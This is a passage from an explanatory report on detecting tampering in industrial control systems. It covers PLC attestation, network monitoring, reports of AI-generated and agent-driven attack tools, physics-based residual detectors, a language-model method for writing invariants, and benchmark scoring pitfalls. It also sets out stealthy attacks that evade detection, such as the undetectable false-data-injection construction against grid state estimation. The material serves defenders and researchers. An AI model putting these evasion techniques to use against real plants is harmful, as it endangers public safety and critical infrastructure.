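It also proves what the device was running only at the moment of the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Suppose an altered program is present for one hour a week and the verifier checks once a week at a random moment. The chance that the check falls in that hour is

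1 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.6%.

Checking the controller's program every ten minutes would reveal an alteration. A weekly check would not detect it if the attacker knows the schedule and can restore the original program before each check.

A digital signature on a program serves a different purpose from attestation, which checks what the controller is running. Later Triconex devices use signatures for programming, but the certificates needed to sign are on the programming workstation. CISA points out that attackers who control that workstation could sign their own code. Attestation would then confirm that the controller was running a validly signed program, even though the attackers wrote it.

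### Watching the network for program downloads

A monitoring device on the control network can detect when someone sends a program to a PLC, which engineers call a download. The device can copy the traffic, decode the PLC's protocol and raise an alert when it sees a command that changes the program or the controller's operating mode. It can then check whether the command came from a listed engineering workstation during scheduled maintenance. The FBI and its partner agencies recommend this kind of monitoring.

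The method's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on the PLC or the engineering workstation to report the change. Even Stuxnet's hidden code had to reach the PLC, and a separate device could have recorded it if it travelled over a monitored network.

The monitor has to be able to decode the traffic, though. Triton used an undocumented protocol for programming the safety controllers, and several vendors of monitoring products added detection for it after the malware became known. If attackers use the expected workstation during a maintenance window, the download also looks legitimate unless someone compares its content with the approved change. Zhou and colleagues list other routes that avoid the network, including memory cards, a hardware debugging port and tampering before delivery. In the 2026 attacks, some PLCs were reachable through cellular modems, whose traffic may never pass through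 a monitor in the control room.

Monitoring also cannot reveal a change made before monitoring began, because the operator will have recorded the altered PLC's behaviour as normal.

In June 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a reliability standard, CIP-015-1, that will require US grid operators to collect data on traffic inside some of their control networks and to detect and evaluate unusual activity. Earlier rules concentrated on the boundary of these networks. Compliance starts in 2028 for control centres and 2030 for other covered sites. The commission also ordered an expansion of the standard to cover certain access-control and monitoring systems outside the protected boundary. The standard leaves out many smaller grid facilities, and it does not apply to waterworks or chemical plants.

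### AI-generated tools that look like monitoring software

Some attackers now disguise their tools as plant monitoring software. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), issued by the NSA and four other agencies, describes AI-generated scripts that can read and write the memory, configuration and ladder logic of Siemens controllers. The targeted models include versions built for safety functions. The agencies do not identify the attackers, but think they are studying US plants, testing their tools and preparing to cause disruption later.

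The disguise makes some warning signs less useful. The agencies advise looking for connection patterns that suggest an automated script instead of a person, but a control server's routine polling produces such patterns too. A write command from a computer other than an engineering workstation is better evidence, as is a configuration change without a work order.

According to the NSA and its partners, AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working attack tool. Attackers still need to understand the plant, but they can learn about it by using the tool to read the PLC's data.

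On 5 December 2026 the FBI issued a broader warning about AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI said attackers had used such agents since at least October against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure organisations, automating everything from the first scan to data theft. It named no victims. CISA had also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

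The attacks in these accounts end in stolen data rather than altered controllers, but theft can be a first step towards alteration. In the attacks described in AA26-097A, the intruders copied project files before changing them. The FBI now wants basic containment, such as isolating a system, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. That makes sense for an office server, but isolating a plant controller at the wrong moment can disturb the process. AA26-097A tells owners to analyse the impact of defensive measures before deploying them.

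### Recovering the logic from inputs and outputs

A monitor can also check what a PLC does without reading its program. If the controller normally closes the inlet valve at a certain level, a record of levels and valve commands should show that rule, and a later command that breaks it is suspicious. Zhou and colleagues built a method called SRLR that works out such rules automatically from only the PLC's inputs and outputs, so it suits operators who can't share their code.

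SRLR uses symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of data. A neural network proposes formulas, SRLR calculates the commands each one would have produced, and the formulas that best match the recorded commands guide the next proposals. SRLR penalises complicated formulas and leaves out the worst-fitting data, which are probably outliers. It can also split the record into periods when the controller followed different rules.

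Once it has a formula, SRLR compares the PLC's actual commands with the predicted ones:

e = (1/T) × Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|

Here yₜ is the actual command at time t, ŷₜ is the predicted command, and T is the number of readings. For the tank, let 1 mean an open inlet valve and 0 a closed one. If the PLC holds the valve open for 10 of the last 60 readings when the predicted command is 0, and the commands match for the other 50, e is 10/60, or about 0.17. The method smooths this score over time and raises an alarm when the smoothed score passes a threshold.

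The researchers first tested detection on a simulated frequency controller for a power grid modelled on Great Britain's. The controller switched between two formulas when its input error passed 0.1, and SRLR estimated the switching point at 0.0979. They then injected false commands, changed the controller's settings or disabled it for short periods. SRLR's F1 scores for the three attacks were 0.998, 0.996 and 0.982. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacked readings that the method catches, with 1 being a perfect score.

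A neural network that simply predicted the commands did almost as well, scoring 0.992, 0.974 and 0.973. On this test, SRLR's main advantage was that an engineer could read its formula and see which rule the controller had broken.

The second test used records from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. SRLR derived 15 rules from seven days of normal operation, and the researchers applied them to four days that included 36 attacks. In one attack, the attacker switched off a pump that should have been on according to the recovered rule. SRLR scored 0.83, against 0.76 for the best of the other methods. About 98% of the readings it flagged came from attacks, but it flagged only 72% of the readings from attacks. That share rises to 92% if a single alarm during an attack counts as catching all of it.

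These figures are probably better than a plant would get. For every method, the researchers tried all possible alarm thresholds on the test data and reported the results for the one with the highest F1 score. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which readings come from an attack.

The SWaT attackers also changed sensor and actuator values, not PLC programs, so the evidence that SRLR detects a changed controller comes mainly from the simulation. The recovered formulas couldn't detect 11 of the 36 SWaT attacks because the falsified sensors had no fixed relationship to the commands. The researchers added simple range limits for such sensors, which catch a false value only if it is outside the normal range.

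SRLR assumes the sensor readings have not been falsified. If the monitor takes both readings and commands from the PLC's memory, an altered PLC can falsify them so that they match. Zhou and colleagues suggest connecting SRLR to equipment that monitors the PLC's inputs and outputs directly. They also exclude controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, because no short formula describes them. SRLR would probably not work on most learned controllers for the same reason.

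The hardest case for this method is the kind of change the FBI found in 2026. Shutdown logic is usually dormant, so normal records contain few examples to recover it from. Engineers could produce examples on a test system, which Zhou and colleagues say operators often have. But even with the right rule, the monitor would detect no difference until a shutdown was needed and did not happen. In the tank, that would be when the water passed 3.8 m with the inlet still open. With the water rising 0.12 m a minute, staff would then have 100 seconds before the tank overflowed.

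Operators can detect an alteration earlier by testing the shutdown, for example by feeding the PLC a level signal of 3.8 m while the tank is half empty and watching whether the valve closes. This test would not detect an alteration set to act only on a later date.

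## Can the physics of a plant expose false readings?

Other instruments can expose a false reading if they contradict it. If the operator display shows a steady level of 2.0 m while the flow meters show 20 litres more entering the tank each second than leaving it, at least one reading must be wrong. Staff can notice this without inspecting the PLC's program or knowing how an attacker got in, but they need a model of how the tank fills and flow readings that the attacker has not falsified to match the displayed level.

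For more than forty years, engineers have compared sensor readings with models of the plant to find broken equipment. In *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) caution that engineers designed those methods for accidents and random faults, not for an attacker who tries to stay below the alarm limit. The cause of a mismatch can also be unclear, because a stuck sensor can look the same as an attacker replaying old readings.

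### From a prediction to an alarm

The model predicts the next level from the last reading and the measured flows:

ŷₖ₊₁ = yₖ + (Q_in − Q_out) × Δt ÷ A

Here yₖ is the last level reading, Q_in and Q_out are the flows, Δt is the time between readings and A is the tank's cross-section. If the last reading was 2.00 m, the model predicts 2.12 m a minute later. The residual is the difference between the reported and the predicted level:

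rₖ₊₁ = yₖ₊₁ − ŷₖ₊₁

An attacker who replays old readings makes the display show 2.00 m again, so the residual is −0.12 m. That is about 8.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two readings (0.014 m), and sensor noise almost never produces so large a gap.

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single residual is larger than a threshold, |rₖ| > τ. A threshold of three standard deviations catches small changes, but on a tank with one reading a minute, noise alone would cause about four false alarms a day. At five standard deviations, there would be about one false alarm every three years, and the test would still catch the replay. A plant with a thousand such checks would still have almost one false alarm a day. These figures assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the model is exact, so a real plant would probably have more false alarms.

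The choice of model matters as much as the threshold. Some detectors predict a sensor's next reading only from its own recent readings:

ŷₖ₊₁ = α₀ + Σ αᵢyᵢ

The weights αᵢ come from fitting the formula to normal records. Such a model is nearly useless against replay, because the replayed readings are normal and follow one another in the usual way. A better model also includes what drives the process:

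xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + buₖ, yₖ = cxₖ

In the tank, x is the true level and u is the net inflow in cubic metres per second. The constants a and c are 1, and b is 6 because a net inflow of 1 m³/s would raise the level by 6 m a minute. In a larger plant, a, b and c become matrices, which engineers either derive from physical laws or estimate from records. In their experiments, Urbina and colleagues found that models that use both commands and readings detect attacks better than models that use readings alone. When commands are unavailable, a model that links several sensors does better than one that treats each sensor separately.

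### Slow drift and the limit set by the meters

An attacker could instead make the reported level rise 0.005 m a minute more slowly than the water. This shifts each residual by only about a third of a standard deviation, too little for the single-step test to detect. But after ten minutes, the gap between the reported and actual levels is 0.05 m. When the residuals are added, the random errors of the intermediate readings cancel, so the total still has a standard deviation of 0.014 m, and the gap is about 3.5 times that.

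A stricter threshold on this total delays the alarm:

| Threshold | False alarms from noise, one check a minute | Average time to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations (0.042 m) | about 4 a day | 9 minutes |
| 4 standard deviations (0.057 m) | about 1 every 11 days | 12 minutes |
| 5 standard deviations (0.071 m) | about 1 every 3 years | 15 minutes |

A common way to keep such a total is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Urbina and colleagues give this version:

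S₀ = 0, Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ, and S then resets to zero. Subtracting the allowance δ at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up. In their experiments, tests that keep a history of the residuals performed better than single-step tests.

This version would work poorly on the tank because |r| averages 0.011 m from noise alone and only 0.012 m with the drift. Keeping the sign of each residual and running a separate sum for each direction works better, because the noise cancels out while the drift accumulates. With an allowance of 0.002 m, the sum grows by 0.003 m a minute and passes 0.05 m after about 17 minutes.

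The allowance is necessary because flow meters are also imperfect. If the inflow meter reads 0.83 litres per second too high, an error of under 2%, the predicted level rises 0.005 m a minute too fast. The residuals are then the same as those from the false drift, so no statistical test on these instruments can distinguish the two. An allowance of 0.002 m a minute prevents alarms from flow errors of up to 0.33 litres per second, but a false drift of 0.002 m a minute will also never set off the alarm, however long it lasts.

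### Relations that must always hold

The tank balance is an invariant, which *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) defines as a mathematical relationship among physical or chemical properties of a process. Some invariants, such as this one between a tank's level and its flows, hold at all times, while others hold only in a particular state. For example, the inflow meter should read about zero when the inlet valve has been closed for a while.

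Engineers can write invariants from a plant's design, without any record of attacks. *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (Adepu and Mathur, 2016) tested one hand-written invariant, placed in a controller, against three types of stealthy attack. Even this simple experiment showed that the method would be hard to implement in an operating plant.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a later test of a larger set of invariants on SWaT, the research water-treatment plant in Singapore. The invariants immediately detected 10 of 18 attacks at a hacking event. Six of the eight missed attacks did not disturb the process while the researchers were watching, so there was no physical anomaly to find. No invariant covered the other two, one involving a cleaning stage and the other the water's chemistry.

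In that test, the checks ran inside the PLCs in one version and on the server that archives the plant's data in another, so an attacker who controlled a PLC could have defeated either version.

### Detectors that learn normal behaviour

Writing invariants for a whole plant takes expert time, so many researchers train a detector on normal records instead. One such detector, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses the plant's readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. Because it is trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct abnormal readings badly, and the reconstruction error serves as the residual. Other detectors forecast the next readings. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, finds the main ways readings vary together and measures how far new readings depart from them.

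Researchers usually compare detectors by F1, the score Zhou and colleagues used for SRLR. It is calculated from precision, P (the share of flagged readings that really come from an attack), and recall, R (the share of attack readings that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A detector with a precision of 0.904 and a recall of 0.349 has an F1 of 0.504. About 90% of its alarms are correct, but it misses almost two-thirds of the attack readings. Its F1 is low because high precision cannot make up for low recall.

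Those figures are for PCA, the best of six conventional detectors in an experiment by Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), reported in *PIA*. The experiment suggests a reason for the low recall. In a water network, most of the variation comes from daily demand and pumps switching on and off. A false tank level that stays within its usual range adds little variation by comparison, so a detector that has learned the overall pattern barely reacts to it.

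### A language model that writes the residuals

In PIA (physics-informed agents), a language model writes a set of physical relations before the detector goes into use, and a short program then checks them without the language model. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested it on BATADAL, a public set of simulated data from a city water network with hourly values for 43 signals. The signals are seven tank levels, twelve pressures, and the flow and status of eleven pumps and one valve.

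The model receives a description of the plant, with the meaning and units of each signal, the layout, the tank dimensions and the rules for switching pumps. It can also examine a year of normal data with four tools:

- One summarises each signal.
- Another looks for correlations between signals and any expression the model proposes.
- A third fits a proposed relation to one part of the data and tests it on another. It reports the false-alarm rate and how much of an artificial change the relation would catch, such as a sensor value shifted by half a standard deviation.
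- The last one combines the relations into a complete detector and lists the signals that none of them covers.

The model never sees an attack. It revises its relations until it submits a set of between 4 and 24.

Each relation has the form

rₜ = gₜ − (θ₁h₁,ₜ + θ₂h₂,ₜ + … + θ₀)

where g is the quantity to predict, the h terms are the quantities that should explain it, and the θ values come from a least-squares fit to normal data. For the small tank, the language model might choose the change in level as g and the two flows as h. The fit would then find a coefficient of about 6 for the inflow and −6 for the outflow, even if nobody had supplied the cross-section. The program scales each residual so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the largest passes a threshold. The relation behind the alarm shows which equipment to check.

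With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, PIA reached an average F1 of 0.878 on seven test attacks, against 0.504 for PCA. PIA's precision, at 0.885, was about the same as PCA's, but its recall was 0.874, against 0.349 for PCA. On another seven attacks in a separate six-month record, PIA's F1 was 0.824, against 0.628 for PCA. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, PIA scored 0.731 on the test attacks, still well above the conventional detectors.

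The gain came mainly from four attacks that hid their effects behind false readings. PIA with Opus kept its alarm on for 82% to 99% of each attack's duration, while no conventional detector did so for more than 36% of any of them. In one attack, the attacker replayed a pumping station's pressure readings, which no longer matched the live readings from its neighbour. In two others, a tank's false level reading was inconsistent with the pressures at a connected valve and pumping station.

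PIA mostly missed the last test attack. The attacker altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the monitoring system stayed within its normal range. PIA with Opus raised an alarm for only 19% of the attack's duration, around a single sudden change, and every other detector did about as badly or worse.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When the language model was given the plant description but could not test its relations on data, F1 fell by 0.28 for Opus and 0.22 for Sonnet. The relations it proposed made physical sense but were too loose for this network. When it was given the data but only a one-sentence description and signals with meaningless names, Opus still reached an F1 of 0.858, and Sonnet reached 0.842, better than with the full description. In that version, though, Opus identified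 the right component for 71% of the attacks instead of all of them.

BATADAL has been public for years, so the language models' training data may have included descriptions of the network and the attacks. That is a less likely explanation for their high scores if they do almost as well in the test with meaningless names, which don't identify the network.

A more serious gap is that none of the six other detectors used physical equations written by an engineer. The results are good evidence that specific physical relations work better than general pattern-learning on this data, and that a language model can write those relations in a few minutes. But they don't show whether the language model does as well as an engineer would.

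The test also favoured physical checks because the signals came from a simulation, the network had many meters, and the attacks lasted between 24 and 110 hours. Hourly data would be far too infrequent for the small tank, which overflows in 17 minutes.

### Results from a working water plant

Mined invariants, which a program finds in plant records, have done much worse on SWaT, where the pumps, pipes and sensor faults are real. An audit of the plant's full attack record found that these invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks (36% to 44%). Nijsse, Su and colleagues report this figure in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) and trace it to Geumhwan Cho's *Attack-level failure analysis of invariant-rule-based anomaly detection in industrial control systems* (*Mathematics*, 2026). They explain that some attacks affect stages without the necessary meters, and others stay within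 the plant's normal noise.

Nijsse and colleagues obtained similar numbers with their own invariants. Their program related each tank's change in level to the flow meter readings, and each pump or valve to the flow it should produce. To allow for noise, it set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residuals in normal data. One SWaT attack lowered a level reading by 1 mm a second while the meters showed the tank filling, which violated the invariant relating level to flow.

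With five invariants, the program caught 12 of 35 attacks (the researchers counted two adjacent attacks as one). With nine, it caught 20, and the share of normal readings that broke an invariant rose only from 0.21% to 0.36%. However, the researchers introduced the looser settings after the first set had missed a ten-hour attack that drained water from a filtration stage, and an operator would not have had that hindsight. They also counted an attack as caught if more than 1% of its readings broke an invariant, which is a generous standard for an alarm.

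On WADI, a related test network for water distribution, seven invariants caught only 3 of 14 attacks. Some of the water that consumers draw is unmetered, so the program could not find a reliable balance for any tank. On a power-plant testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the program found only three weak relations. Operators can discover such gaps before an attack by running the program on their own records of normal operation and checking which relations hold.

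*INVARLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to help extract invariants, did much better and detected 29 of the 36 SWaT attacks. This suggests that better invariants can catch some of the attacks that the audited ones missed. But the detector raised only 22 separate alarms, so some alarms must have counted for more than one attack. An operator who was already dealing with an alarm might not have realised that a new attack had begun.

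PIA detected all seven BATADAL test attacks in four of its five runs. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did not test it on SWaT, so this result doesn't show that it is better than the invariants tested there. The attacks in the two datasets also differ. Zhou and colleagues classify 19 of the 36 SWaT attacks as tampering with pumps, valves and other actuators, and the other 17 as tampering with sensor readings, so a score on SWaT only partly measures how well a method finds false readings.

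### Looking at the pattern of residuals

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) examines how a group of residuals is distributed instead of how large each one is. The paper's model estimates the plant's condition, predicts the next readings, and uses the residuals to correct its estimate. This correction keeps the model close to the real plant, but it can also make the model follow a slow false drift.

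The detector compares the last 60 residuals with normal ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single sensor, it is

D = ½ × [σ̂²/σ² − 1 + μ̂²/σ² + ln(σ²/σ̂²)]

where σ is the normal standard deviation of the residuals, σ̂ is their recent standard deviation and μ̂ is their recent average. Normally μ̂ is about zero and σ̂ is about equal to σ, so D is close to zero. If the residuals still average zero but have only half their usual spread, D rises to 0.32. That could happen if an attacker supplies a plausible level without realistic noise, and a test of the average alone would miss it. The false drift of 0.005 m a minute, with normal noise, gives a D of only 0.06. With several sensors, the formula uses matrices, so D also rises when two sensors stop varying together as they normally do.

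The method scored an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT. The next best, a large neural network called TranAD, scored 0.825. The method had higher precision, at 0.910 against 0.885, and slightly lower recall. The difference was statistically significant, but an operator would hardly notice it. The method's clearest advantage is speed. It takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, compared with 75 milliseconds for TranAD, so it could run on a small computer beside the equipment.

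It also detected one gradual SWaT attack after 43.5 seconds, while TranAD took 88 seconds, but one attack is weak evidence of a general advantage. On WADI it scored only 0.615, partly because three of the attacks changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the usual noise and partly because the residuals did not quite follow the normal distribution that the formula assumes.

### How the scoring changes the score

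A detector can have a high F1 score and still miss most attacks. In the version of the SWaT data that Nijsse and colleagues used, which has a reading every five seconds, the ten-hour attack accounts for about 7,200 of the 10,931 attack readings. A detector that caught all of this attack, missed the other 34 attacks and never raised a false alarm would have a recall of about 0.66 and an F1 of about 0.79, not far below the best scores above. Nijsse and colleagues also found that making a detector blind to three chosen attacks changed its F1 by less than 0.01.

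Many studies also use point adjustment, a rule that counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Staff may need only one alarm, but the rule makes it much easier to get credit for detecting long attacks. Suppose an attack lasts five hours, with one reading a minute, and a useless detector flags 1% of readings at random. The chance that it flags at least one of the 300 attack readings, and so receives full credit, is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On SWaT, a detector called *SC-GAT* scored 0.28 without point adjustment and 0.92 with it.

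*INVARLLM* reports a similar jump in F1, from 0.29 on the raw results to 0.86 after two corrections. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) counted alarms raised up to 15 minutes after an attack ended as detections, because physical effects can last, but the shortest SWaT attack took only two minutes. The same study left out five labelled attacks because they had no physical effect. That is fair for a method that monitors only the process, but it means that the labels describe what the attackers did and not always what happened in the plant.

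Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, criticise the labels for another reason. Public datasets mark each reading only as normal or attack, although a frozen sensor, a slow drift and a valve that keeps switching call for different responses. The researchers sorted the attack periods into five types of behaviour and tested whether a standard classifier could tell them apart. On SWaT its score fell from 85% for normal against attack to 38% for the separate types. (This was a macro F1, which averages the scores for all types equally, so rare types count as much as common ones.)

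Some of that drop was inevitable, because choosing among several answers is harder than choosing between two. The types also came from the researchers' own formulas, and the two people who checked a sample of 60 by eye had helped to design them. The comparison between datasets is more useful. Frozen readings are common in SWaT, repeated patterns in WADI, and sustained drift and oscillation in the power-plant data. A detector can therefore do well on one dataset just because it suits the behaviour common there.

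Researchers also keep using the same old recording. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets*, from the Singapore university that runs SWaT, lists recordings as recent as March 2026, but Nijsse and colleagues still used the one from December 2015. Reusing an old recording makes it easy to compare new methods with earlier ones, but researchers can also adjust their methods to attacks they already know, as happened with the ten-hour attack.

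### What a score means when attacks are rare

About 12% of the readings in the SWaT attack record come from attacks. A working plant may go for years without an attack, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. After its corrections, *INVARLLM* flagged 76% of attack readings and 0.13% of normal ones on SWaT, with a precision of almost 99%. At the same rates, a plant with only one hour of attack a year would have about 46 minutes of correct alarms and more than 11 hours of false ones, so precision would fall to about 6%.

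Whether staff could tolerate this depends on how the 11 hours are spread out. Three long false alarms a year would be a nuisance, but with several hundred short ones, staff would learn to ignore the system. F1 would be the same in both cases. Some detectors are also set to allow a much higher rate of false alarms. Kreso and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of checks on normal data would raise an alarm, which is about 14 a day for a single tank checked once a minute.

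Normal operation also changes over time. Between SWaT's seven normal days and its attack record, the readings of some chemical sensors shifted by up to 18 standard deviations because reagents ran down and probes became dirty. One of Nijsse and colleagues' detectors had an F1 of only 0.27 because of this shift and a scaling error. When they left these sensors out and fixed the error, its F1 rose to 0.76. A plant operator could also leave these sensors out, but would then have no check on the water's chemistry, which an attacker might want to change.

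Language models still have this problem when they act as the detector. When researchers at RWTH Aachen University tested one on SWaT, it raised alarms almost constantly, according to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*. PIA avoids this because the language model only writes the checks, and an engineer can read each one before it is used. If a pump wears out or the plant adds a pipe, the engineer can replace the affected relation and keep the rest.

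Operators can measure a detector's false alarms by running it on their own plant for several months, but they have few or no real attacks on which to test detection. Urbina and colleagues therefore propose comparing detectors by how much harm an undetected attacker could do at a given rate of false alarms. With an allowance of 0.002 m a minute, an attacker could hide a 2 m rise in the tank's level, enough to make it overflow, in just under 17 hours. Halving the allowance would double that time to 33 hours, but a flow-meter error of more than 0.17 litres per second, a third of one percent of the inflow, would then eventually set off a false alarm.

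## What if false readings agree with the physics?

An attacker who falsifies only the tank's level reading contradicts the flow meters, but can avoid this by also falsifying a flow reading. Suppose the attacker holds the level reading at 2.0 m and lowers the inflow reading from 50 litres per second to 30. The reported inflow now equals the outflow, so the model predicts a steady level and the residual contains only noise. The water still rises 0.12 m a minute. No test on these three readings can detect the attack, because a balanced tank would produce the same readings.

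A more sensitive detector would not help. The operator needs either a reading the attacker can't change or knowledge the attacker doesn't have.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

The mathematics is clearest for power grids. A control centre cannot measure everything, so it uses state estimation, which computes the condition of the whole grid from many imperfect measurements. In the simplest version, the readings depend linearly on the unknowns:

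z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknowns (usually the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, or buses), and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H contains the effect of each unknown on each reading, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more readings than unknowns, and the control centre calculates the estimate that fits them best:

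x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives accurate meters more weight. The centre then compares the readings with those the estimate implies, and raises an alarm if the total mismatch is too large:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Now suppose an attacker adds an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW multiplied by H is the identity. The new residual is

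(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The estimate is wrong by c, however large c is, and the test gives the same result as before.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) introduced this class of attack. Even existing methods for finding several bad readings that mask one another can miss it because, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain in an extended version of the paper, they all use the same residual test to decide whether anything is wrong.

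Three meters are enough to show the effect. Two lines carry unknown amounts of power, x₁ and x₂, into a substation. One meter measures each line and a third measures the total:

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂, z₃ = x₁ + x₂

If the meters are equally accurate, the size of the residual works out as |z₁ + z₂ − z₃| ÷ √3. Suppose each meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 MW and the alarm threshold is 3 MW, which noise alone exceeds in about 0.3% of checks. The true flows are 60 and 40 MW. Leaving out the noise, the results are:

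| Readings (MW) | Estimated x₁ and x₂ (MW) | Residual (MW) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 100 (all true) | 60 and 40 | 0 | no |
| 72, 40, 100 (meter 1 false) | 68 and 36 | 6.9 | yes |
| 72, 40, 112 (meters 1 and 3 false) | 72 and 40 | 0 | no |

In the second row, each meter's reading differs from its fitted value by 4 MW, so the control centre can tell that a reading is wrong but not which one. In the third row, the false readings have the form Hc with c = (12, 0), and the centre accepts an estimate that is 12 MW too high.

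Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such an error. Here m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. In a large grid, far fewer than m − n may be enough, because each unknown affects only the meters near it. In a standard test system with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, changing 10 meters was enough in most cases to falsify one chosen unknown.

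This attack is harder to carry out on a real grid. The attacker must know H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service and is normally available only in guarded control centres. Many meters are inside protected substations. Liu, Ning and Reiter add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that an error calculated from the linear model may have less effect on large grids, where the model becomes inaccurate.

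A more accurate model does not remove the blind spot, however. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, give the equivalent error for the full nonlinear model, in which a function h(s) replaces Hx:

a = h(s + δ) − h(s)

The false readings then match a grid in condition s + δ instead of s. This error depends on s, so the attacker must also know the grid's current condition fairly well. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which such an attack shifted the output of a state-of-the-art estimator by more than 50% of its nominal value without triggering an alarm.

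Such an error can also affect grid control, because operators use the estimate to decide how much each power station should produce. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), the optimisation software then works from an incorrect picture of the physical network.

### Which meters to protect

Securing meters 1 and 2 rules out undetectable errors in the three-meter case. Any such error has the form (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂). If the attacker can't change the first two readings, c₁ and c₂ are both zero, so the third entry is zero too. The attacker can still falsify meter 3, but its reading will then contradict the other two.

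The same argument works for any number of meters. Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the secured meters. An undetectable error must leave those meters unchanged, so H_P c = 0. If H_P contains n independent rows, the only solution is c = 0.

The choice of meters matters because the rows have to be independent. Securing a second meter on line 1 would add nothing, because x₂ would still be open to attack. Bobba and colleagues proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) that protecting such a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. They also considered checking some of the unknowns independently instead of securing more meters.

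A basic set has as many meters as the grid has unknowns, which Bi and Zhang say could be several hundred in a large grid. In the 300-bus test system, one bus serves as the reference, which leaves 299 unknown angles. The operator would therefore have to secure 299 of the system's 1,122 meters, or just over a quarter.

An operator who can't afford that can protect only the most important unknowns, such as those at heavily loaded substations. Bi and Zhang proved that a group of unknowns is safe from undetectable errors if and only if the secured meters alone are enough to calculate it. In the small example, securing meter 1 is enough to protect x₁. In a grid, the secured meters usually have to form a connected tree that links the chosen buses to the reference bus. Finding the cheapest tree is computationally hard, and an exact method may take days on the 300-bus system. Bi and Zhang's approximate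 method finds a nearly optimal solution in seconds.

If a utility secures its meters in random order over several years, an attacker may still be able to falsify many of the unknowns until the work is almost complete. Bi and Zhang's method can instead protect the unknowns in stages, starting with the most important.

These proofs assume that an attacker cannot tamper with a secured meter. They also rule out only errors that create no inconsistency, and a small inconsistency can still pass as noise. With meters 1 and 2 secured, an attacker could add 5 MW to meter 3. The residual would be 2.9 MW, just below the threshold, and each estimated flow would be 1.7 MW too high. Securing the meters is still a large improvement, because without it the error could be any size.

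Noisier meters leave more room for such errors. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) tested a detector designed for small false changes on a 14-bus system. When measurement noise exceeded about 8% of the system's reference values, an attacker could shift the estimated state by 5% without detection.

### How much harm can an undetected attack do?

State estimation checks each set of readings separately. In a tank or a chemical reactor, the defender can also check whether each reading follows from earlier readings and commands. But *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes cases where even a perfect model would not help. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the commands should have produced while driving the plant into a different state. Some plants are also vulnerable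 to zero-dynamics attacks, in which a sequence of commands changes the internal state of the process without affecting any measured output. Highly nonlinear or chaotic processes are also a problem, because a model can't predict them well enough.

Most attackers have less control than that, and a detector can still limit what they can do. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the alarm threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they weigh the largest deviation per unit of time the attacker can cause without an alarm against the average time between false alarms.

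The two main kinds of residual test differ clearly on this measure. A test that checks each residual separately lets the attacker add an error of almost τ at every step. A cumulative sum test lets the attacker use up the threshold once, and then add only the allowance δ at each step.

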